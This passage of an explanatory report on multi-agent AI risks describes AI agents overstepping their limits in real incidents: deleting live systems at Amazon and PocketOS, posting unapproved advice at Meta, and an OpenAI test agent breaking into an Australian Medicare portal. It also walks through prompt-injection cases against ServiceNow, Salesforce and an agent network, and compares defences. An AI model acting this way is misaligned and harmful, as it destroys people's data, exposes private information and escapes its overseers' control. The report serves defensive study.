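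An attacker can also keep trying. An honest mistake that an agent makes once in 100 tickets leaves the other 99 fine, but an attacker whose planted text works once in 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 (1 − 0.99^200), even without learning from the failures. A correction rate measured on honest mistakes therefore does little to predict how a chain will handle an attack. Repeated attempts do leave traces, and David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining the text.

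### The ServiceNow flaw

In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated a confused deputy attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. Costello used an account that could file support tickets but not read other people's to file a ticket containing a planted instruction. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarise tickets, but it called on a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, which Costello's account could read.

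The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to an account and to e-mail records out of the company.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. By default, the product put agents in the same team and let them find and call one another. Recommended precautions include having a person supervise the powerful agents and putting agents with different duties in separate teams (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni sells a tool that monitors these agents, so it gains from publicity about the risk, but ServiceNow's reply leaves little doubt that the agents behaved as Costello described.

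TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed three similar flaws between mid-September and mid-November 2026. Each could have let an attacker use planted text to send out a user's data with almost no action by the user. The researchers who found the flaws saw no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack.

### Microsoft's test of an agent network

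Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger group, with more than 100 agents on an internal platform. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each agent acted for a particular person, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings and trade goods, and they had weeks of conversation history before the tests.

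In one test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent, asking it to hand over its owner's private data and pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed private data and chose the next recipient itself. The message returned to the first agent and went on circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. None of the agents recognised the attack, and the message stopped circulating only because they reached their limits on the number of actions.

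In another test, the attacker obtained data from an agent without ever contacting it. The attacker gave a second agent a pretext for questioning the first, and the second agent wrote its own friendly questions. Over five messages, it obtained the owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation, and passed them to the attacker. The questions did not mention the attacker, so the first agent could not tell where the request had come from.

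Checking with other agents could make things worse. When three fake accounts vouched for one another's invented request, many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up supporting evidence.

Some agents, however, refused to accept the fake accounts' agreement as proof. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. A shared forum can evidently spread caution as well as false claims, though one agent that objected to the false accusation received more downvotes than upvotes.

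Microsoft Research doesn't report how often each attack succeeded over repeated trials, which models resisted, or how much the warnings reduced the success rate. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also old models. The tests show that such attacks can spread without further help from the attacker, but a company can't use the results to estimate its own risk. The researchers suggest limiting how many times agents can forward a message and recording which agent sent what to whom.

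### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also reveal private data by misjudging who should see it. Suppose one assistant serves a whole department. A manager asks it to help plan a colleague's redundancy, and the next day the colleague asks it what is changing in the team. If both conversations are in the same context, the answer may draw on the manager's plans.

Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They attribute it partly to training, in which a model usually deals with one person at a time and gets little practice at tracking who is allowed to know what. Free-text handoffs add to the problem, because the next agent can't tell which details the sender meant to pass on and which it should have removed.

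Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on the setting. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, relies on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's medical data can properly go to a doctor but not to a bank's loan officer. An access list enforces such norms poorly, because an assistant may have good reason both to read the data and to write to the loan officer about something else.

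Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% for meeting summaries, a figure from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023). That paper used 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each one, three people discussed a secret about a colleague, who then joined the meeting. The model had to summarize the meeting for everyone present and was told to respect privacy. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of summaries, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. When GPT-4 summarized each transcript ten times, it revealed the secret at least once for 80% of them. Telling it to reason step by step made no real difference.

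An older model, InstructGPT, leaked the secret only 9% of the time. But it also left out information that everyone needed in 64% of its summaries, compared with 10% for GPT-4, so its lower leak rate probably came from writing less, not from better judgment. All these models are more than three years old, so the 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for current agents.

Newer tests still find many leaks. *CI-Work* (2026) gave agents office tasks involving both essential and confidential information. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Leaks were more common where agents passed on more of the essential information (a correlation of 0.40), so a company that pushes its agents to be more helpful may also get more leaks.

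*AgentCIScope* (October 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The researchers ran every task five times in each set-up, for a total of 56,160 runs. Leaks were widespread, and repeating a task exposed some that a single run had missed. Agents protected passwords and explicit identifiers far better than information about people's circumstances and behaviour. However, the researchers kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something, so the leakage rates should be higher than in ordinary office work.

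Some leaks are clearly avoidable. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes leaks by three different agents and two cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the same scenarios without leaking. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Opus leaks.

Giving each person a separate context prevents an agent from mixing up their conversations, provided that nothing else connects the contexts. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* described such a connection. OpenAI had isolated each account's workspace, but all the workspaces could reach the same internal service and read data that others had left there. Researchers at Check Point used this gap, together with prompt injection, to move e-mail data from one account to another. OpenAI has since closed the route.

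### Two harmless permissions

A company can also make a data leak possible by combining permissions that each look safe. Shapira (2026), in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?*, gives the example of an agent that can read customer data but not change it. The permission looks low-risk until someone connects the agent to a chain that ends in a public channel.

In the five-agent chain, the scanning agent can read the details of every machine but can't send anything outside the company. Suppose the reporting agent can e-mail outside consultants but can't access the machines. A security team that reviewed the two agents separately would probably approve both. Together, they could send an outsider a list of the company's unfixed weaknesses, although nobody decided that any agent should be able to do that.

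The number of combinations to review also grows faster than the number of agents. If ten connected agents can read confidential data and ten others can send messages outside the company, the team has 20 agents to review but 100 pairs, plus any routes that pass through other agents.

According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), Salesforce's agents could read text that anyone had submitted through a public web form, look up customer records, and show links or images to users. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that planted text could make an agent combine these abilities to send out company names and deal sizes, without anyone clicking on anything. They told Salesforce in June 2026, and by 18 August the company had fixed the fault that let the data out. The leak required all three abilities, so blocking one was enough to stop it, even if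 planted text could still mislead the agent.

### Defences and their cost

Some defences try to stop a model from following planted text, either by training the model or by adding a detector. They often seem to work very well until an attacker adapts to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of such adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested, and in the other, more than 90% of the time against twelve defences.

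Other defences use separate software to restrict what the agent can do, even if planted text misleads the model. These have worked better, although the evidence is thin. In a small preliminary test reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on one such defence succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards.

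Restricting an agent can also stop it from doing its job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured this cost for ten defences, using 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task required the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow some helpful instruction in outside text. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
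|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards results that seem to contain an attack | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Progent | Adjusts the agent's access to tools during the task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan first, then checks any departure from it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

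CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program can't change in response to what the agent finds. On AgentDojo, an older set of tests in which only 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan, it let almost no attacks succeed and still completed many tasks. Companies often fix the order of an agent's tasks in advance, as did most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. CaMeL could suit such jobs well, but an agent that investigates an outage needs more freedom to change its plan.

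Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist planted instructions, had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 55% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded. But ordinary Llama completed only 10% of tasks, and 12% of attacks against it succeeded, so the training improved the model's general performance much more than its security.

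Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that many companies would keep. They used a single standard style of attack and acknowledge that it is weak against the newest models. Some of the researchers also helped develop DRIFT, although they report its losses plainly.

These defences protect one agent at a time. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem specific to chains, in which one agent retrieves private data, another rewrites it and a third sends it out, and each step looks acceptable on its own. The software labels sensitive data and untrusted instructions, and carries the labels from agent to agent. It holds back any action that is hard to undo, such as an e-mail to an outsider, until it has checked the whole route. If private data is about to leave without authorisation, it blocks the message.

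On four sets of tests, SafeFlow cut the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by four to five percentage points, to about 91%. This is a much smaller loss than in *AgentDyn*, but the tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. It relies on a language model to assign some of its labels. When the researchers disguised the attacks with known techniques, 19% to 32% succeeded, and they don't report a test with an attacker who had studied SafeFlow itself.

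To prevent leaks that don't involve an attacker, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping private values away from the agents. An agent that writes to a customer could work with a placeholder such as "account balance", and ordinary software would insert the real figure after checking that the recipient is allowed to see it. The agent then can't reveal the figure, but it also can't notice if the figure looks wrong, so this method suits routine letters better than investigations.

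David C recommends that when an agent reads outside text, its permissions should drop to those of the person who wrote it. Under this rule, the agents in the ServiceNow case could not have opened the confidential ticket, because the account that wrote the planted text couldn't open it either. In a chain of agents, the restriction would have to pass along with the text. The fixing agent would then lose its power to change settings whenever a plan drew on a description that a contractor could edit, so a person would have to approve some good repairs.

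## Failures in real deployments

Agents at companies have deleted live systems and exposed private data. Four cases from December 2025 to June 2026 have enough public detail to examine, because a company involved in each has given its own account. Three happened during ordinary work and the fourth during an AI company's internal test.

### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change the system behind Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them. The engineers made the changes without a second person's approval,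 which AWS normally requires.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error". It had told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

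These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or dispute the 13 hours. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad but disagree about whether Kiro's choice was also part of the cause.

Amazon's public reply and the Financial Times report also disagree about an earlier disruption, which employees linked to an older Amazon assistant. In the reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times quotes Amazon as blaming users "in both instances" and saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Amazon apparently accepts that something happened but denies that it reached customers.

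Neither account explains what Kiro was trying to fix or how soon anyone noticed the deletion. Bad data may also have contributed, if Kiro was working from a wrong description of the system.

### An answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours other staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

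A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. In Meta's view, the employee who acted on the answer could have prevented the exposure by checking it. The Verge objects that a human expert might have tested the advice before sharing it. Meta has not published the question, the advice or the change the employee made. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports an employee's claim that other security problems made the incident worse.

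According to Meta, the agent only posted its answer. This led to the exposure because the employee who read the post had the access needed to follow its advice. The post was labelled as written by a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Recording where advice came from is useful, but in this case it didn't lead the employee to check the advice.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found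 one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, but it also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, which hosted its data. The agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single request, in nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. By the next morning, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full.

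Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular tasks. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower keys existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were lost. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere. The recovery supports Abdelwahab on this point, though Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once.

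When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Its answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any log. But the answer does fit the events, and the error it describes resembles the scanning agent's mistake about the orders server, since both agents mistook a live system for a test system. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, which makes Claude.

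### The Medicare portal

The agent in the fourth case had no permission to use the files it reached. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, it was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

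OpenAI later told the Australian government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

Apparently nobody noticed the intrusion for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI e-mailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, and government staff first read the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the e-mail. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,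 acknowledged that the company's procedures had fallen short. OpenAI attributed its delay in notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

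Reports disagree about how many government websites the agent got into. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that it breached at least four. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it accessed three, and that by November Albanese was calling the hack minor.

### What caused each failure

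| Case | Speed | Broad permissions | Bad data | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No sign of it | Yes, by both accounts | Unknown | None reported |
| Meta | No | Only permission to post | Yes, the wrong advice | One agent, then a person |
| PocketOS | Left no time to intervene | Yes | Probably, a wrong guess about the volume | None |
| Medicare | No sign of it | None granted, but the portal had a flaw | None reported | None reported |

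Broad permissions were a clear cause of the failures at Amazon and PocketOS. Bad information contributed to the failure at Meta and probably to the one at PocketOS. There are no reports of an error passing from one agent to another in any of the four cases. False beliefs did spread between agents in the AI Village's search for a nonexistent contact list and in the July 2026 message-board incident, but neither was ordinary work on a company network.

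### Why so few cases involve several agents

The simplest explanation is that few companies run chains of agents at all, as Reid and colleagues found.

Some failures may also be hard to trace. IT-Online's *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (2026) gives an example from Heino Gevers of the security company Mimecast. An employee pastes a database password into a shared channel, and another department's assistant, which has permission to read the channel, copies it into its own index. No single step breaks a rule. Separate tools record the employee's action, the data and the agent's action, and Gevers says piecing these logs together afterwards rarely works. Mimecast has a commercial interest in this warning, and Gevers names no company where such a leak happened.

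Even when the logs survive, a failure involving several agents can look like a failure of one. If the fixing agent shut down the orders server, an investigator would find the agent's request in the log and could conclude that its permissions were too broad. To find the original guess, the investigator would have to trace the error back through the plan, the ranking and the inventory entry to the scanning agent's notes.

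Public databases can also omit such details. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are partly AI-generated. Its summary of the Meta case, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), mentions the agent's bad advice but not the employee who followed it. A search of the summaries for errors that passed through a handoff would therefore miss this case.

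The five sources in the entry for the Amazon case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), include Amazon's reply and three news articles based on the Financial Times report, so they provide much less evidence than five independent sources would. The editors had to estimate the date, and they created the entry almost four months after the event. Software then classified AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. Counts based on such entries can show which kinds of incident reach the press, but not how often agents fail.

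Companies can often keep failures to themselves. Amazon's internal report on the Kiro incident never became public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders know about the Amazon and Meta cases because employees or internal documents reached journalists, and about PocketOS because its founder wrote about it. All these failures had visible effects. If a chain of agents writes a wrong status into an inventory and nobody notices, journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

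AI companies have also had wide discretion over what they disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI published its first six incident reports later that month. The Medicare case wasn't among them, probably because OpenAI handles cases that affect outsiders more slowly.

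The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them. Albanese has promised such a duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation behind his promise was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and the government did not publish the review's findings. A rule for AI companies might not cover a retailer whose own agents shut down its server.

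### Whether the risks are new

Security specialists disagree about whether agents create new risks or expose companies to old ones more often. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Amazon similarly says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption.

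The incidents give this view a good deal of support. A second person's approval might well have stopped Kiro, and a key with narrower permissions would have stopped the agent at PocketOS. Companies used both precautions long before they had agents. The flaw in the Medicare portal would have let in a human intruder too. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show that fast, automated damage isn't new either. AWS had a far more serious outage than the Kiro one in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

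Others accept that access matters but argue that agents use it differently from people. Abdelwahab points out that an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user wanted. A person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata gives a similar warning about agents that repair failing services. Reid and colleagues add that interactions between agents can cause failures outside any one organisation's controls. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Machine speed, identical copies and untraceable handoffs would reduce those opportunities further.

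The four cases only weakly support the argument about speed. Nobody could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS in nine seconds, but a script sending the same request would have been just as fast. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for months, so a slower agent would probably not have been caught either. Scale seems to have mattered more there, because OpenAI found the intrusion only in a review of billions of runs. TechTarget reports that one of the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had also gone undetected for months.

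There is even less evidence on copies and handoffs. None of the four cases clearly shows many copies of an agent making the same mistake. OpenAI said that its "models" had been active on several Australian websites, which could mean that separate runs went wrong in similar ways, but it hasn't published enough to tell. The handoff at Meta was easy to trace because the agent had posted its advice where employees could read it, but two agents exchanging messages in the background might leave much less of a record.

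The cases do show agents taking harmful steps that nobody had asked for. Broad access made it possible for the agent at PocketOS to delete the database, but doesn't explain why it tried. A person fixing a login problem in a test system would have had little reason to search unrelated files for another key and then use it to delete a storage volume. The key had been dangerous since PocketOS created it, and it became more dangerous once the company had an agent that might search for it.

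The Medicare case is the weakest example of inherited access, because nobody had given the agent access to the files. A human intruder would normally know about the break-in, but OpenAI took almost two months to discover what its agent had done. Australian ministers are now considering an offence of failing to prevent such behaviour. Head Topics reports that the hack broke no current law, though the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

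Cosgrove's view is therefore a good guide to where a company should look first, since two of the four failures depended on permissions that somebody could have narrowed in advance. It is less useful for the orders server, because the fixing agent is supposed to be able to shut down unused machines. A review of its access could find no problems, and the server would still go offline. Meta's case is the closest real example, since the employee apparently had the access needed to make the change, and the mistake was in the advice.

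## Keeping errors from spreading

A company can protect the orders server by catching the wrong label before an agent acts on it, or by restricting the shutdown so that it does little damage and someone can quickly reverse it. Catching the label early takes less effort, but it requires evidence that didn't come from the scanning agent.

### Checking the label at the first handoff

Before the scanning agent passes the entry "unused test machine" to the ranking agent, an ordinary program could check the server against a source the scanning agent didn't write, such as the network's connection records. If the program counted connections over the past 30 days, daytime included, it would find thousands from the company's online shop. It could then hold back the entry and alert a person.

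In the experiment by Singh and Pawar, checks between agents reduced the survival rate of planted errors from 60.7% to 16.2%. The share of reports with no planted errors remaining rose from 18.6% to 68.6%. Each check was a program that compared the figures in a message with reference figures, allowing a difference of up to 2%. The three checks added about 0.9 seconds to a run in which each agent took three to five seconds.

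Only one of the checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm, rejecting a correct figure. A company should expect a higher share of false alarms, because the researchers planted two or three errors for every question, while most entries in an inventory are right. If 2% of 8,000 entries were wrong, a check that caught 75% of those errors but also flagged 1% of the correct entries would flag 120 wrong entries and 78 correct ones. About two in five alarms would then be false.

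The checks may also have made the reports read slightly worse. The reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency with the checks, 4.16 without any, and 4.44 with a single check at the end. But the end check couldn't change a report, so the gap between 4.16 and 4.44 presumably comes from variation between runs, and the smaller drop from 4.16 to 3.93 may too. The scores also didn't reflect whether the figures were true, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

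Without an outside source, a model checking another agent's work can only judge whether it seems plausible. Singh and Pawar asked four models to find suspicious figures in the first agent's output without seeing the company filings. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, found 51% of the planted errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87%. All four were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher or lower. The label "unused test machine" is just as plausible, so even a stronger model would probably accept it if it read only the label.

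Singh and Pawar also recommend checking a claim before an agent saves it to memory. The company should likewise check the label before the scanning agent writes it into the shared inventory.

### Tracking where each claim came from

When no outside source can settle a claim, software can still keep it marked as unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues built a protective layer that does this for every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a store of claims it has already confirmed. For each claim, the store records the source, the time and the other claims that support or contradict it. The layer passes on claims that the store supports. If the store contradicts a claim, the layer returns the message to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

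Many new claims are neither supported nor contradicted, and the layer handles these in one of three modes. The fast mode tags them as uncertain and forwards them. The balanced mode looks for outside evidence when a claim comes from an influential agent, such as a coordinator, and tags the rest. The strict mode looks for evidence on every uncertain claim.

The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks and compared the layer with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard checks only whether one agent may hand work to another. The token counts below are per usable result. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

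| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results free of the claim and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Protective layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Protective layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Protective layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

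AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out many false claims, but the agents then rarely produced anything usable. The fast mode gives most of the layer's benefit. The strict mode uses nearly twice as many tokens as the balanced mode and raises usable results by only two points. In a related test with no defence, a run used 7,365 tokens, so even the fast mode roughly triples token use.

The fast mode did worse than average in LangGraph on false claims that looked like company policy, keeping out only 58% of them. The researchers built the knowledge base that the layer searched for evidence, and it may have covered the planted claims better than a company's records would. Their main results don't include how often the layer blocked true claims. Nearly all the results free of the false claim were usable, so the layer seldom ruined a whole job, but a usable report could still be missing true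 facts that the layer blocked.

The label on the orders server would count as uncertain. The fast mode would pass it to the ranking agent with a tag, and the balanced mode would probably do the same, because the scanning agent is not a coordinator. The strict mode would search for evidence, and it would block the label if it could read the connection records.

A tag helps only if something acts on it, and agents often ignore contrary evidence in their own logs. A safer option is a fixed software rule that blocks the shutdown of any machine whose status still carries the tag, even if the fixing agent requests it. This rule creates some work for people. If the scanning agent lists 200 machines as unused and the company can confirm 150 automatically, someone has to ask about the other 50.

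### Testing the result against the original request

The company asked for weaknesses to be fixed without interrupting the business, but the instruction that reaches the fixing agent is "switch off this machine". The company should therefore store the original request where no agent can rewrite it, and test the result against it. For example, a program could place a test order before and after each change, and restart the machine if the second order fails.

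A test like this has to be able to stop or reverse a change. The end check in Singh and Pawar's experiment could only record errors, so nearly as many survived as with no checks. Xie and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed only the blocking from the strict mode. The layer still used 34,991 tokens per run, but only 3.1% of the results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

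A company can also have a person or an AI review the plan before the fixing agent starts. The reviewer would compare each step with the original request and look for evidence that switching off the server won't interrupt anything. An AI reviewer would need access to the connection records, since the plan contains only the wrong label.

### Choosing where to repair

When a chain keeps producing bad results, a company may not be able to afford close checks on every agent. REPA, the model that Yu and colleagues use to predict how errors spread, can also suggest which agent to repair. It takes the drop in quality at each agent and subtracts the part that came from earlier agents:

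own drop = total drop − (share inherited × drop at the earlier agent)

If several agents feed into one, REPA subtracts a share for each and treats any negative result as zero. Suppose quality falls by 0.5 at the ranking agent and 0.4 at the planning agent, and the planning agent normally inherits 70% of any drop at the ranking agent. Then 0.35 of the planning agent's drop came from the ranking agent, and only 0.05 originated at the planning agent. If the scanning agent's work hasn't got worse, the full 0.5 drop originated at the ranking agent, so the company should start there.

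The researchers tested this by disabling selected agents in six workflows and then restoring the instructions of just one agent. Accuracy was 17% with the faults in place, 31% when they used REPA to choose which agent to restore, and 32% in workflows without faults. Restoring a random agent, the last agent or the agent with the largest total drop worked less well. The repair was easy because the researchers still had the original instructions, whereas a company may have to work out what the right instructions are.

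In a separate test with no faults to repair, the researchers retrieved passages relevant to each question and gave them to one agent that REPA had chosen. Accuracy was an average of 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. REPA's method used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the passages to every agent. Its accuracy relative to that approach was 4 points higher on the largest model, 2 points lower on the smallest, and more than 2 points lower on the third.

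The 19 points therefore measure the value of extra evidence on clean questions, not how well REPA stops an error from spreading. A company would also have to collect measurements before using REPA, and the researchers settled on about 100 as a practical number. Still, the result suggests that giving the connection records to one well-chosen agent could provide much of the benefit of giving them to all five.

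### Limiting access and actions

If the wrong label gets past every check, the damage depends on what the fixing agent can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, gives detailed advice on this.

The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and that systems reject any agent not listed in a central register. If the five agents shared one account, that account would need permission to shut down machines, so the scanning agent would have that permission too. The logs would also show only the shared account, making it harder to tell which agent had acted.

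Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. The fixing agent's credentials could cover only the machines and actions in this week's plan, and exclude deleting data. That would prevent the kind of improvisation that deleted the PocketOS database, but it wouldn't keep the orders server running, because switching it off is in the plan.

Access should also narrow each time one agent delegates to another:

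sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions the subtask needs

The symbol ∩ means that the sub-agent gets only what appears in both sets, so its access can never exceed its parent's, however many times agents delegate. A sub-agent that updates one laptop might get access to that laptop for 30 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that each delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it, and that agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

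The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, when the system starts. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component that a support agent uses. The agent still relies on its earlier authorisation, so the attacker can reach account functions that should require a new check. The agencies recommend rechecking identity and permission before every privileged action.

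An identity check alone would not protect the orders server, because the shutdown request really comes from the fixing agent. The final authorisation should also check something about the machine itself, such as whether it has handled an order in the past day. If a person approved the plan on Monday and the shutdown runs on Thursday, this check would use Thursday's data.

Caps limit how many times an agent can repeat a mistake. Suppose the scanning agent has mislabelled 40 working machines, including the orders server, and the fixing agent may shut down five machines a day. If someone notices the mistake after the first day, 35 of the machines are still running. The orders server has a one-in-eight chance of being among the first five shut down. The cap has to cover all copies and sub-agents together, because 20 copies with a limit of five each could shut down 100 machines a day. The cap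 also slows correct work, so 200 correct shutdowns would take 40 days.

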